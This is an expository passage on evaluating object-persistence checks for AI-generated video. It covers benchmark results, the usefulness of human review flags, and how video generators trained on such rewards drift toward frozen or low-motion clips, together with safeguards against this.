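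Yang and colleagues tested RoboProbe on RP-Bench, a collection of robot videos. They asked a narrower question, whether each video had a persistence error, meaning that an object duplicates, appears from nowhere or vanishes while in view. Two annotators independently labeled all 761 generated videos and could mark a label as unsure. Only then did they discuss their disagreements. Agreement should be measured before this discussion, which is meant to make the labels match. The annotators agreed on 94.6% of the videos, with a kappa of 0.856.

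Much of the agreement between the two annotators comes from videos that both considered sound. One annotator marked 191 videos as faulty and the other marked 190, but only 170 videos were on both lists. They disagreed on 41 of the 211 videos that at least one of them marked, or about one in five.

These counts also show how well a person would do as a check. The first annotator flagged 89% of the videos the second considered faulty and 3.7% of those the second considered sound.

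### Including sound videos and separating the generators

A test also needs videos without persistence errors, ideally mixed in with the others so that annotators don't know which kind they are watching. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), reviewers judged whether videos were real or generated, and 22.8% of their judgments on real videos were "generated". Labeling persistence errors is a different task, but annotators could raise false alarms there too. Nobody annotated the 130 real recordings in RP-Bench, so there is no human false alarm rate to compare with RoboProbe's rate of 12.3% on them.

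Pooling videos from several generators can make a check look better than it is. In RP-Bench, people found persistence errors in 12.6% of the videos from Cosmos3 Nano and 56.2% of those from Wan2.2 5B. A program that recognized each generator's visual style and scored every video by its generator's error rate would reach an AUROC of about 0.71 on the generated videos without checking for missing or duplicated objects. Adding the real recordings as a sixth, error-free group would raise the AUROC to about 0.76.

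An imaginary program that gave every video from the same generator the same score would have a higher AUROC for persistence than the 0.729 of RoboJudge-9B, a video judge trained partly on videos from four of the five generators. Within any single generator, however, the program would score exactly 0.5. Results for each generator therefore show whether a check can tell that generator's faulty videos from its sound ones.

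### What RP-Bench found

These are the AUROCs for object persistence, with Gemini 4 Argon judging 16 frames per video as the comparison:

| Videos from | Scored videos | With an error | RoboProbe | Gemini alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABot-PhysWorld | 130 | 18 | 0.947 | 0.843 |
| Cosmos 2.5 | 131 | 20 | 0.926 | 0.872 |
| Cosmos3 Nano | 237 | 30 | 0.934 | 0.928 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 125 | 38 | 0.955 | 0.920 |
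| Wan2.2 5B | 127 | 71 | 0.977 | 0.851 |
| All, including real recordings | 880 | 177 | 0.957 | 0.919 |

RoboProbe does better on every generator's videos, so its lead on the pooled videos doesn't come from recognizing which generator made them. Its lead ranges from 0.006 to 0.126 across generators, but most of these comparisons rest on only a few dozen faulty videos.

The pooled lead is 0.038, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.017 to 0.058. To calculate the interval, Yang and colleagues drew 2,000 random samples of tasks and recomputed the lead for each. They kept each task's videos together because they share a starting picture and instructions. Treating the videos as independent could have made the interval too narrow.

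RoboProbe's persistence rules were developed on a separate set of videos, some of them from Cosmos models. On the three generators not in that set, RoboProbe's AUROC was 0.966, compared with 0.901 for Gemini. The check therefore seems to work on unfamiliar generators, at least for the same kind of robot task.

AUROC understates the difference for an editor who works down a list of videos from most to least suspicious. Average precision describes this situation better. It is calculated by finding, for each faulty video, the share of videos up to and including that one that are faulty, then averaging these shares. If the order is faulty, sound, faulty, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83. For persistence, RoboProbe's average precision was 0.855 and Gemini's was 0.709, while a random order would give about 0.20.

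### How much of this comes from tracking

Gemini's answer is half of RoboProbe's persistence score, so the lead of 0.038 measures what tracking adds to a strong vision-language model judge. Most of the performance can be achieved without tracking. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.911 with the same frames and question, although Gemini 3.8 Flash scored only 0.829. Earlier automatic evaluators scored much lower, with AUROCs between 0.487 and 0.676.

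Yang and colleagues report no separate AUROC for the tracking half, so we don't know how well it would do by itself. They do report separate AUROCs for their check on movement without contact, which also averages a measurement with Gemini's answer. On the 583 videos where the measurement worked, the measurement alone scored 0.803, Gemini alone scored 0.762, and the full check scored 0.883. This suggests that measurements and judges can detect different errors. But the contact check uses different rules and models, so its scores don't show how well the tracking half would do alone.

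The results also provide little evidence about disappearance, since only 4 of the 163 reviewed errors were vanishing objects. Even if the vanishing rule caught all four, its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 40%. If the check instead ranked all four below every error-free video, its AUROC could still be about 0.94.

The videos are also short. The average length across 802 of them was about 108 frames, while the café clip has 960 frames and a cut. None of these results shows how the check would perform on a long film with many characters.

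### Finding the right moment

A flag should also lead the reviewer to the error. RoboProbe's median distance of 5 frames from the annotator's mark comes from a sample of the faulty videos. Over all 173 videos with a marked frame, the results were:

| Reported frame | Within 5 frames | Within 10 frames |
|---|---|---|
| RoboProbe | 49% | 61% |
| Gemini | 36% | 58% |
| Always the middle frame | 9% | 17% |

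RoboProbe's advantage over Gemini nearly disappears at a tolerance of 10 frames. Gemini can choose only from the 16 frames sampled from the clip. In a 108-frame clip, these are about 7 frames apart, so one is always close to the error. In the café clip, they would be 64 frames apart, while RoboProbe's detector would still examine every third frame. Its advantage in locating errors may therefore be larger in long videos, although nobody has tested this.

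### When people and models have to find the errors themselves

The task in RP-Bench is to decide whether a video contains a particular kind of error. Spotlight, the collection of 600 generated clips described at the start, has a harder task, which is to list every error with its start time, end time and an explanation. Chinchure and colleagues tested people and vision-language models on it, but no trackers.

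An answer matches a reference error only if at least 70% of the marked interval lies inside the reference interval and a language model rates the answer's explanation at least 7 out of 10 for similarity to the reference explanation. Suppose a cup is missing from second 3 to second 4. A reviewer who writes "the cup disappears" and marks seconds 2.5 to 4.5 gets no credit, because only half of that interval lies inside the reference interval. Marking seconds 3.2 to 4.2 would meet the 70% requirement, because 80% of that interval lies inside it.

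| Who looked for errors | All reference errors matched | Appearance and disappearance errors matched |
|---|---|---|
| People | 26.8% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.6% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, asked about each type of error separately | 13.3% | 1.5% |

People matched appearance and disappearance errors least often of the six error types. One reason may be that these errors are usually brief, which makes the required overlap harder to achieve.

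People's lead over Gemini on appearance and disappearance errors is small and uncertain. The human test covered only 80 clips, which would contain about 36 such errors if they were typical of the whole collection. The difference between 12.1% and 9.0% would then amount to about one error.

The percentages also don't penalize a model for reporting errors that aren't there. Qwen3-VL reported about 4,700 errors in the 600 clips, while the reference list has 1,604. Each reference error can match only one report, so at least 65% of Qwen3-VL's reports matched nothing on the list. Some of those reports may describe real errors that the annotators missed, but a reviewer would have to check them all.

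The study dates from November 2025 and tested models from that year, so its scores are a poor guide to current models. Gemini 4 Argon's result on RP-Bench doesn't show how much has changed, because answering a yes-or-no question about a short clip is much easier than listing every error in it.

### Labels that can't test a permanence check

Larger collections of faulty videos often label permanence failures together with other problems. *BrokenVideos* (Lin, Peng and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,254 generated videos with the faulty regions marked. Its categories include a "sudden disappearance or identity swap" and clothing or age that changes between frames. It doesn't report counts or results by category, so its figures don't show how well a model finds vanished objects.

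Marking regions also works better for some errors than for others. An annotator can easily outline a melted face or a second cup, but when a cup vanishes, the annotator can mark only the bare table. Lin and colleagues also used SAM 2 to carry the annotators' masks through each video. People inspected and corrected the results, but any mistake they overlooked could favour a check that uses SAM 2 as well.

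*GeneVA* (2025) provides crowdsourced labels for shape, motion, physics, visual artifacts and "other", with no separate category for objects that vanish or are duplicated. A developer would have to relabel the videos in either collection before using them to test a permanence check.

Many other human studies, including those for TRAJAN, MSBench and MSVBench, collect graded ratings instead of error labels, so their correlations with automated scores don't show what share of flags are correct.

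### How many flags are right

The share of flags that are correct depends on how common errors are. Suppose 5% of a studio's clips contain an error, and its check flags 90% of faulty clips and 12% of sound ones. The 12% is close to RoboProbe's rate on real recordings, but the other numbers are illustrative. In 1,000 clips, 50 are faulty and the check flags 45 of them. It also flags 114 of the 950 sound clips, so 45 of the 159 flags, or about 28%, are correct.

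The check could still be useful. An editor who reviews only the flagged clips watches 159 instead of 1,000 and misses five errors. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious a missed error is and how long it takes to dismiss a false flag.

A stricter cut-off would change the balance. The table compares the example with a cut-off that flags 75% of faulty clips and 1% of sound ones:

| Faulty clips | Flags that are right, looser cut-off | Flags that are right, stricter cut-off |
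|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 43% |
| 5% | 28% | 80% |
| 20% | 65% | 95% |

About 20% of the RP-Bench videos contain a persistence error. A studio whose generator makes these errors less often would see a larger share of false flags at the same cut-off, even if the check worked just as well on each clip, and that share will grow as generators improve.

False alarms are harder to avoid in long videos. Suppose a check divides an error-free video into 20 segments and has a 12% chance of wrongly flagging each one. If the segments are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.88²⁰, or about 92%, and the average number of false flags is 2.4. At 24 frames per second, 20 segments as long as an average RP-Bench clip last only 90 seconds. Keeping the chance of any false flag below 10% would require a false alarm rate of about 0.5% per segment.

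False flags in real segments are not independent. If a shiny cup causes a tracking error in one segment, it will probably cause errors in others, so false flags tend to cluster in certain videos. This lowers the chance of at least one false flag below 92%, but the average number stays at 2.4. For a long film, the number of false flags per minute is therefore more informative than whether the film received any flag.

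### Whether flags help reviewers

No published study appears to have tested whether flags from tracking checks make human reviewers faster or more accurate. In the closest work, *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues studied 15-second product advertisements made by their company's own system. Their flags come from vision-language models, one of which compares each scene with the product's catalogue photos, much as an identity check compares a character with a reference picture.

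Five reviewers examined 120 advertisements with the flags visible. Two reviewers then examined 60 of the advertisements with the flags hidden, and one of them had also taken part in the first round. On those 60 advertisements:

| | Flags shown | Flags hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes marked as showing the product wrongly | 58% | 26% |
| The same, for the reviewer who did both | 57% | 19% |
| Median time per review | 4.1 minutes | 2.9 minutes |

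Flags made people mark far more scenes, and the extra time they spent doesn't seem to explain the increase. When reviewers without flags took at least 4.1 minutes, they marked only 35% of scenes, compared with 65% for the majority who had reviewed the same advertisements with flags.

Flags may also help a tired reviewer. One reviewer checked the same advertisements with and without flags. Without flags, this reviewer marked 25% of scenes in the first 20 advertisements, 21% in the next 20 and 12% in the last 20, while the median review time fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With flags, the shares were 61%, 50% and 59%. One person's record is weak evidence about reviewers in general.

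An increase in marks doesn't necessarily mean the marks are more accurate. On 120 other scenes, labeled by people who hadn't seen any flags, the product judge found 26 of 29 defective scenes, but only 26 of its 56 flags were right. In the main study, reviewers accepted 75% of the judge's product findings. The reviewers may have found real defects they would otherwise have missed, or they may have trusted the judge too much. Agarwaal and colleagues cannot tell which, because they have no independent labels for those advertisements.

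On the 120 independently labeled scenes, the judge flagged 90% of defective scenes and 33% of sound ones. In the main study, it flagged 70% of all scenes. If its error rates were the same there, roughly 65% of the scenes in the main study were defective, so reviewers with flags marked about the right share and reviewers without flags missed more than half of the defects. But if the judge raised more false alarms on the new advertisements, the true share was lower and some of the extra marks made by reviewers with flags were wrong.

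People who label videos without help may miss defects too, so some of the judge's apparent false alarms may have been real defects. The same problem could affect RP-Bench, although its two annotators agreed closely and answered a more specific question.

The longer review times don't show that flags would slow down a film editor. The reviewers had to play nearly all of each advertisement and vote on every finding, so flags could only add work. In a two-hour film, an editor could save time by going straight to the flagged moments, but would then miss any error that the check missed. Even reviewers who watched everything often overlooked unflagged problems. In scenes that several people reviewed with flags visible, 26 of the 29 unflagged problems were marked by only one person, compared with 30 of the 260 flagged problems.

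A better experiment would plant errors in otherwise sound clips, randomly assign which reviewers see flags for each clip, and make some of the flags deliberately wrong. Comparing the share of planted errors that reviewers find with and without flags would measure how much the flags help, and the share of wrong flags they accept would measure over-trust. Leaving some planted errors unflagged in clips that have other flags would show whether flags distract reviewers from the rest of the picture.

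## What happens when generators are optimized against the checks

Developers can also use a check to train the generator. In reward-based training, the generator makes videos, a program scores them, and the training procedure changes the generator so that high-scoring videos become more likely. If the score comes from a permanence check, the generator may learn to keep a cup on a table from disappearing. It may also learn any other habit that raises the score, and the easiest is to show a still picture of the cup.

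### Why a frozen clip passes

Suppose the generator draws the café once and repeats that picture for all 960 frames. The cup's track runs from the first frame to the last, so it doesn't trigger the vanishing rule. No track starts late, so nothing pops in. If the first frame contains one cup, every other frame does too, so the cup doesn't trigger the duplication rule either. The permanence term of the World Consistency Score is 1, and DynSC-Eval's spike rate and event rate are both 0. VBench's subject-consistency score is 1 because every frame is identical to the first frame and to the one before it. The distances between points on the cup never change, and the similarity between the woman's face in the first and last frames is 1.

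These results are all correct, since nothing has vanished, doubled or changed. But the clip is useless because the woman never walks behind the pillar, and none of these rules tests whether she does.

Some checks require something to happen in the video. MBench scores only videos that contain the requested event, and MSBench gives zero to a video without a cut. But a generator could meet MSBench's requirement with a series of still pictures, one per shot.

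Even a generator that never made an error could also raise its reward by showing less motion, without stopping it completely. Trackers make many of their mistakes during fast motion and occlusion, so a slow, empty scene gets fewer false flags. If a reward gave 0 to every video that RoboProbe's persistence check flags and 1 to every other video, the real robot recordings would average about 0.88, while frozen pictures would average close to 1.

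### Other cheap ways to score well

| Shortcut | Why the score rises | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Moving less | Neighbouring frames become more alike | Observed in training |
| Changing the surroundings so that a tracked object can follow the right path | The tracker measures only the object | Described by researchers who trained a generator on mazes |
| Repeating nearly the same picture in different shots | Faces match more closely | Observed in evaluation |
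| Giving a character a generic face | Generic faces resemble one another | Observed in evaluation, in *EntityBench* |
| Showing fewer objects | There are fewer tracks to break | Inferred |
| Avoiding occlusion | Tracks break less often | Inferred |

The shortcuts inferred from how the rules work would reduce flags without making the generator better at preserving objects. If each track has a 2% chance of a false event, cutting the number of objects from 20 to 5 lowers the share of error-free videos with a false flag from 33% to 10%. Similarly, if the woman walks in front of the pillar instead of behind it, the tracker can't lose her there.

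### Choppy and frozen copies of real outputs

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, studied the tendency towards stillness in video editing. A model instructed to change a walking woman's coat, for example, should do so without stopping her walk. The study tested consistency scores and learned rewards rather than rules about masks and tracks, so it can't show how strongly a permanence rule would push a generator towards stillness.

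The researchers took edited videos and made three altered copies of each. The "hold-2" copy keeps every second frame and shows it twice, and "hold-4" keeps every fourth frame and shows it four times. The last copy repeats the first frame throughout. All the copies are as long as the original, so the action in the held copies takes the same time but looks choppy. These are the average scores for 120 edits from eight models:

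| Measure | Original | Hold-2 | Hold-4 | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO similarity over time | 0.869 | 0.919 | 0.950 | 1.000 |
| Warp error (lower is better) | 33.20 | 23.39 | 16.08 | 0.03 |
| VideoReward, motion quality | −0.65 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.13 |
| VideoReward, match with the text | −0.17 | −0.49 | −0.51 | −0.76 |

If the DINO measure averages the similarity of neighbouring frames, about half the comparisons in a hold-2 copy are between a frame and its own duplicate, which gives 1. The other half must then average about 0.838 to produce the overall 0.919. These compare frames that were two steps apart in the original, yet they are only slightly less alike than frames one step apart, which average 0.869. If twice the gap made frames twice as different, the overall average would have stayed at 0.869 instead of rising to 0.919.

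VideoReward, a model trained on human preferences, also gives higher motion-quality scores as motion disappears. Its text scores fall at the same time, so a single total can hide the fact that the two scores are moving in opposite directions.

Li and colleagues also tested a composite score that combines following the instruction, preserving the source video and staying consistent over time. It gave its top score to one of the three altered copies in 97% of cases, compared with the 75% expected from choosing among the four versions at random. Without the consistency part, the figure fell to 62%. The full composite therefore strongly favours less motion, while the remaining parts slightly favour the original. VideoReward's overall score (76%) and VideoScore (80%) are close to chance, which suggests that they are mostly insensitive to the difference.

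People easily told the originals from the hold-2 and hold-4 copies. Twenty-five raters compared pairs of videos and chose the one that better carried out the instruction. They preferred the original to hold-2 in 96% of votes and to hold-4 in 98%. These percentages exclude answers of "about the same", so they may overstate how often people noticed the difference. A vision-language model judge, Claude Opus 4.8, did worse. It scored a different set of edits on a scale of 1 to 7, giving frozen clips an average of 3.71 but hold-2 copies 5.38, slightly above the originals at 5.29.

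The composite had looked trustworthy on the unaltered edits, where its Spearman correlation with human quality ratings was 0.55, compared with 0.46 for VideoReward and 0.18 for VideoScore. A score that agrees well with people on existing outputs can still be unsafe to train on, because training can produce videos unlike those in the test.

### What training did to motion

The researchers then fine-tuned two generators on several rewards. A generator of this kind starts from random noise and removes it in steps. The training method calculates how a small change in the last step would affect the reward, and adjusts the generator accordingly. These are the average changes in motion:

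| Reward | UniVideo | CogVideoX-2b |
|---|---|---|
| Composite | −61% | +19% |
| VideoScore's temporal consistency | −21% | −42% |
| Reward based on estimated pixel motion | −35% | −88% |
| Li and colleagues' motion-aware reward | +1% | +9% |

Optimizing for the composite reward removed most of the motion from UniVideo's edits but increased motion in CogVideoX-2b's output, so the effect depends on the generator as well as the reward. UniVideo's text-match score improved as motion fell, so a developer watching only that score and the composite would have thought the model was improving.

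The 61% fall applies only to edits that had genuine motion to begin with. The average fall over all of UniVideo's edits was 28%. The 61% also seems to come from only six videos. Li and colleagues report that their own reward beat the composite on every video in this group, with p = 0.016 on a sign test. When all n comparisons agree, that test gives p = 1/2ⁿ, which is 0.016 for n = 6. The CogVideoX-2b results come from eight videos.

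Optimizing a single video also reduced motion. Li and colleagues left UniVideo unchanged and adjusted the random noise it used to generate one clip. They first matched the clip's appearance to a reference edit, then raised the consistency part of the reward. Motion fell by 55% in the second phase.

Motion did not fall in the same way when Li and colleagues generated several videos and kept the highest-scoring one. This method can choose only among videos the unchanged generator makes, and few of those are frozen. A studio could therefore use a permanence check to choose among takes with less risk than if it trained a generator with the check. Some risk remains because the take with the least motion may still get the fewest false flags, and the result covers only the samples they tried.

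### Teaching a reward to notice missing motion

To find out why their own reward model overlooked choppy copies, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on its internal features. The classifier separated originals from frozen clips with 96.2% accuracy, but originals from held copies with only 52.9%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. They therefore gave the reward model the differences between neighbouring frames as an extra input:

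Δₜ = tanh(xₜ₊₁ − xₜ)

Here xₜ is the picture at frame t, and tanh keeps each value between −1 and 1, so a few large changes can't dominate. Every Δₜ is zero in a frozen clip, while in a hold-2 copy every second one is zero, a pattern the model can easily learn.

Training used pairs of videos, each made up of an original and an altered copy. It raised the model's estimated probability that the original was better, given by 1/(1 + e^−(r−s)), where r is the original's score and s is the copy's. Some copies were held or frozen. In others, each frame was shifted and rotated at random so that the model would not just learn to reward movement. Training also kept the new scores correlated with those of the earlier model, which already reflected human judgments of quality.

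Removing one part at a time shows what each contributes:

| Version | Prefers the original to hold-2 | Prefers the original to a jittered copy | Correlation with human quality ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 100% | 0.57 |
| Without frame differences | 47% | 67% | 0.56 |
| Without jittered copies in training | 100% | 53% | 0.49 |
| Without the link to the earlier model | 87% | 100% | 0.40 |

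On the 120 edits in the main test, the complete model never gave its top score to a held or frozen copy. It also ranked the original above the copy in 91% to 100% of cases when the copy's motion was suppressed in a way not seen in training, such as a five-fold slowdown or a freeze in the middle. It did less well on smooth but wrong motion. When the altered video took its movement from another clip, the model ranked the original higher in 77% of pairs, while every human vote favoured the original.

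The model is more reliable at comparing two versions of one video than at judging a single clip. One hold-2 copy scored 0.98, higher than many originals, so no fixed cut-off would separate the two groups. Animation with a new drawing only on every second frame has the same pattern as a hold-2 copy, so a reward trained this way might penalize a correctly animated film unless its training included such films as good examples.

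### A capped reward for motion

The same problem occurs when generators make videos from text. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained the generator Wan2.1 on three combinations of rewards. VideoAlign, from the same project as VideoReward, scores motion quality, visual quality and how well a video matches its text. HPSv3 estimates which pictures people would prefer. VBench's dynamic degree is the percentage of videos whose movement passes a threshold.

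| Training reward | Dynamic degree | VBench overall score |
|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 54.17 | 76.02 |
| VideoAlign | 2.78 | 71.04 |
| VideoAlign, with HPSv3 replacing visual quality | 5.56 | 80.39 |
| The same, plus a capped motion reward | 75.00 | 84.13 |

VideoAlign's motion-quality score was part of all three rewards but didn't prevent the collapse. That fits the finding that VideoReward's motion-quality score rises as a clip freezes. With HPSv3, the optimized generator's overall score was higher than the original's even though almost nothing moved. None of these rewards is a permanence check, so a studio that adds a permanence check to an ordinary preference reward may be strengthening an existing bias towards stillness.

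The capped reward uses RAFT, a model that estimates how far each pixel moves between frames. It examines eight pairs of neighbouring frames. If mₖ is the average movement of the fastest 5% of pixels in pair k, the reward is

R = (1/8) × Σₖ min(mₖ/τ, 1), where τ = 6 × (shorter side of the picture)/256.

For a picture 480 pixels high, τ is 11.25 pixels per frame. If the fastest pixels move 4.5 pixels between each pair of consecutive frames, R is 0.4. R reaches its maximum of 1 at 11.25 pixels, so the generator gains nothing by making the scene move faster than that.

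The cap doesn't ensure that the right thing moves. Five percent of an 832 × 480 picture is about 20,000 pixels, or a square roughly 141 pixels on each side. A waving hand of that size could earn the full reward in a café scene where everyone else is frozen, and so could a shaking camera. VBench also uses RAFT to measure dynamic degree, so some of the rise to 75.00 may come from training on nearly the same measure that the test uses.

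Choi and colleagues used a stricter version of the motion reward for SkyReels, a generator that starts from an image. This version subtracts the picture's median movement, which removes much of the effect of a moving camera, and gives no credit for movement that is too slow or too fast. Dynamic degree rose from 64.63 to 72.36 with their training method, but fell to 47.56 and 51.22 with two other methods that used the same rewards. A motion reward can therefore be too weak to offset the others, so developers have to measure the result.

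### Rewards that use trackers

Some developers already train generators with rewards from trackers, but they compare the tracks with a known correct answer. In *PISA Experiments*, Li, Michel and colleagues (2025) trained the generator Open-Sora to start from a picture of an object in mid-air and generate a video of it falling. They first fine-tuned the generator on 5,000 simulated falls. They then used SAM 2 to find the object in each generated video and rewarded the generator for a higher IoU between SAM 2's mask and the simulator's correct mask for the same frame.

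A frozen clip scores badly here. Suppose a box 10 centimetres tall falls from rest in a two-second video with 32 frames. It has fallen 2 centimetres after one frame, 8 after two and 17 after three. A frozen box therefore overlaps the correct one only in the release frame and the two after it, with IoUs of about 1, 0.68 and 0.13, and averages 0.06 over the whole video. The original Open-Sora, which left the object hanging in the air in every example shown, scored 0.069 on real falls.

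The reference also blocks other shortcuts. If it contains six objects, leaving one out lowers the score, provided the reward covers all six. If a character walks behind a pillar in the reference, generating the character in front of the pillar produces the wrong mask. But if little moves in the reference, it does little to prevent the generator from freezing the scene.

The mask reward added only slightly to what fine-tuning had already achieved. The researchers also tried rewards that compared pixel motion or estimated depth with the correct video:

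| Training | IoU, real falls | IoU, new simulated objects | Distance from correct position, new simulated objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.139 | 0.129 | 0.028 |
| With mask reward | 0.142 | 0.145 | 0.032 |
| With pixel-motion reward | 0.136 | 0.071 | 0.022 |
| With depth reward | 0.129 | 0.096 | 0.022 |

On new simulated objects, the pixel-motion reward brought the object closer to the correct position but nearly halved its mask's overlap with the correct mask. The mask reward improved the overlap but worsened the position. Comparing the video with a reference prevents freezing, but training still favours whatever the reward measures. After training with these rewards, objects sometimes blurred, or disappeared after a collision, so even the mask reward did not ensure object permanence.

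In *Wan-R1*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to show a ball rolling through a maze. A tracker follows the ball's centre, and the reward compares its path with the correct one:

R = 0.3E + 0.5P + 0.2F

E is 1 if the whole path is correct and 0 otherwise. P is the share of the path completed before the first mistake. F is the share of background pixels that stay the same, averaged over sampled frames. If the ball gets 6 of 10 steps right before a wrong turn and the maze stays intact, the reward is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.50. A frozen clip gets only the 0.2 for an unchanged maze, while a correct solution gets 1.

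Liu, Zhang and colleagues included F because a generator could otherwise raise its path score by altering the maze, such as by removing a wall. The weights make the penalty mild. Changing 5% of the background throughout the video lowers the total score by 0.01, whereas turning the path with 6 correct steps into a complete one raises it by 0.50. After training, the measured fidelity of the maze rose from 91.2% to 94.1% on regular mazes but fell from 94.1% to 73.0% on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes. The researchers say the fall needs further investigation, so it isn't clear whether the generator was altering the puzzle to raise its score.

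The path reward worked much better than asking a vision-language model whether the video solved the maze. When the model's verdict was the reward, the generator learned to move the ball smoothly along wrong paths. With the path reward, the share of completely correct solutions rose from 33.3% to 61.1% on regular mazes and from 65.3% to 94.4% on 3D ones, but fell from 56.9% to 47.9% on irregular mazes.

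An original film scene has no single correct track. The woman may pass the pillar slowly or quickly, and a reward tied to one version would penalize the others. Even the falling objects have this problem, because a single picture can't always show whether an object is small and near or large and far, which affects how long it should take to land. A shot schedule is a looser reference, since it can require the woman to disappear behind the pillar and come out again but leave her exact position in each frame open.

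### A face score that favours repeated shots

A generator can keep faces similar across cuts by making each shot resemble the last. *Agentic LongLive* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a face score with this weakness. It groups similar faces from the whole video, discards groups with only one face, and, within each remaining group, averages the ArcFace similarities between faces from different shots. The video's score is the lowest of these averages.

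The system from Liu, Yang and colleagues gives a video generator separate pictures of the story's characters, objects and places. With these pictures, the face score fell from 0.334 to 0.191, but the main character matched the description in 62.7% of cases, up from 44.1%, as judged by a vision-language model. Returns to an earlier place also became much more consistent. Liu, Yang and colleagues explain that the original generator carries information over from the previous shot, which keeps some faces alike in neighbouring shots. Another generator, Self-Forcing, had a face score of 0.400 even though 83% of its shots had severe visual faults.

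The researchers used the face score only to evaluate videos, so this isn't an example of a generator learning to exploit it. But a related experiment shows how that shortcut would make videos worse. When the researchers made the generator RAVEN carry information from one shot to the next, the share of shots with the right main character rose from 61.0% to 91.2%, but the share of scene changes that reached the planned place fell from 84.9% to 25.9%, because each shot continued the one before.

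Their main measure of character consistency is harder to exploit. The story's plan determines which shots count, and a shot gets zero if the character should be recognizable but is missing. The generator therefore can't improve its score by showing the character less often. A return to a place counts only if both shots are in the planned location, so a video that stays in one room gets no credit for returns.

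### Combining the safeguards

A developer who trains on a permanence check should at least measure motion separately. Adding the two scores is less safe, because a high score on one can offset a low score on the other. If the reward is 0.8 × permanence + 0.2 × motion, a frozen clip with a permanence score of 1 and a motion score of 0 gets 0.80, the same as a lively clip with scores of 0.75 and 1. If the reward multiplies the scores instead, the frozen clip gets 0 and the lively one gets 0.75.

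The required amount of motion should depend on the prompt, because some prompts, such as one for a still life, call for no motion. In the video edits, human quality ratings had a correlation of −0.09 with the amount of motion and 0.40 with how well the motion matched the source video. A video generated from text has no source to match, but a check can test whether the requested action took place and give no permanence reward if it didn't.

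Even before training starts, a developer can run the planned reward on intact clips and on held and frozen copies of them, and reject any reward that rises as motion disappears. For a permanence check, the test should also include copies with objects removed from every frame, because a video that never shows the teapot may score as well as one that preserves it.

Li and colleagues mention other work on this problem. The LongCat-Video team found that a reward could make the model's videos static, so they used several. DEVIL, a method for evaluating text-to-video output, showed that clips with little movement can get inflated quality scores. DenseDPO trains on pairs of videos with similar motion and on judgments of short segments, which gives raters less opportunity to favour the stiller video.

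Evaluating with a tracker that wasn't used in training can show whether the generator has learned to exploit the training tracker's mistakes. For example, a developer could train with SAM 2 and evaluate with a program that links separate detections. If SAM 2 reports fewer vanished cups but the other program doesn't, the improvement is doubtful. A second tracker wouldn't detect freezing, because every tracker can easily follow a still cup. Liu, Yang and colleagues similarly checked their judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, by having GPT-5.5 repeat its evaluation. Of 94 significant differences between systems, 87 remained significant in the same direction.

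People should also watch samples throughout training. If 5% of the clips show a new fault, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. Reviewers should look especially closely at the clips whose scores have risen most, since a shortcut is most likely to appear there. They need the prompt and a clip that the generator made before training, and they should first check whether the requested action happens, then whether the objects and characters stay consistent through it.
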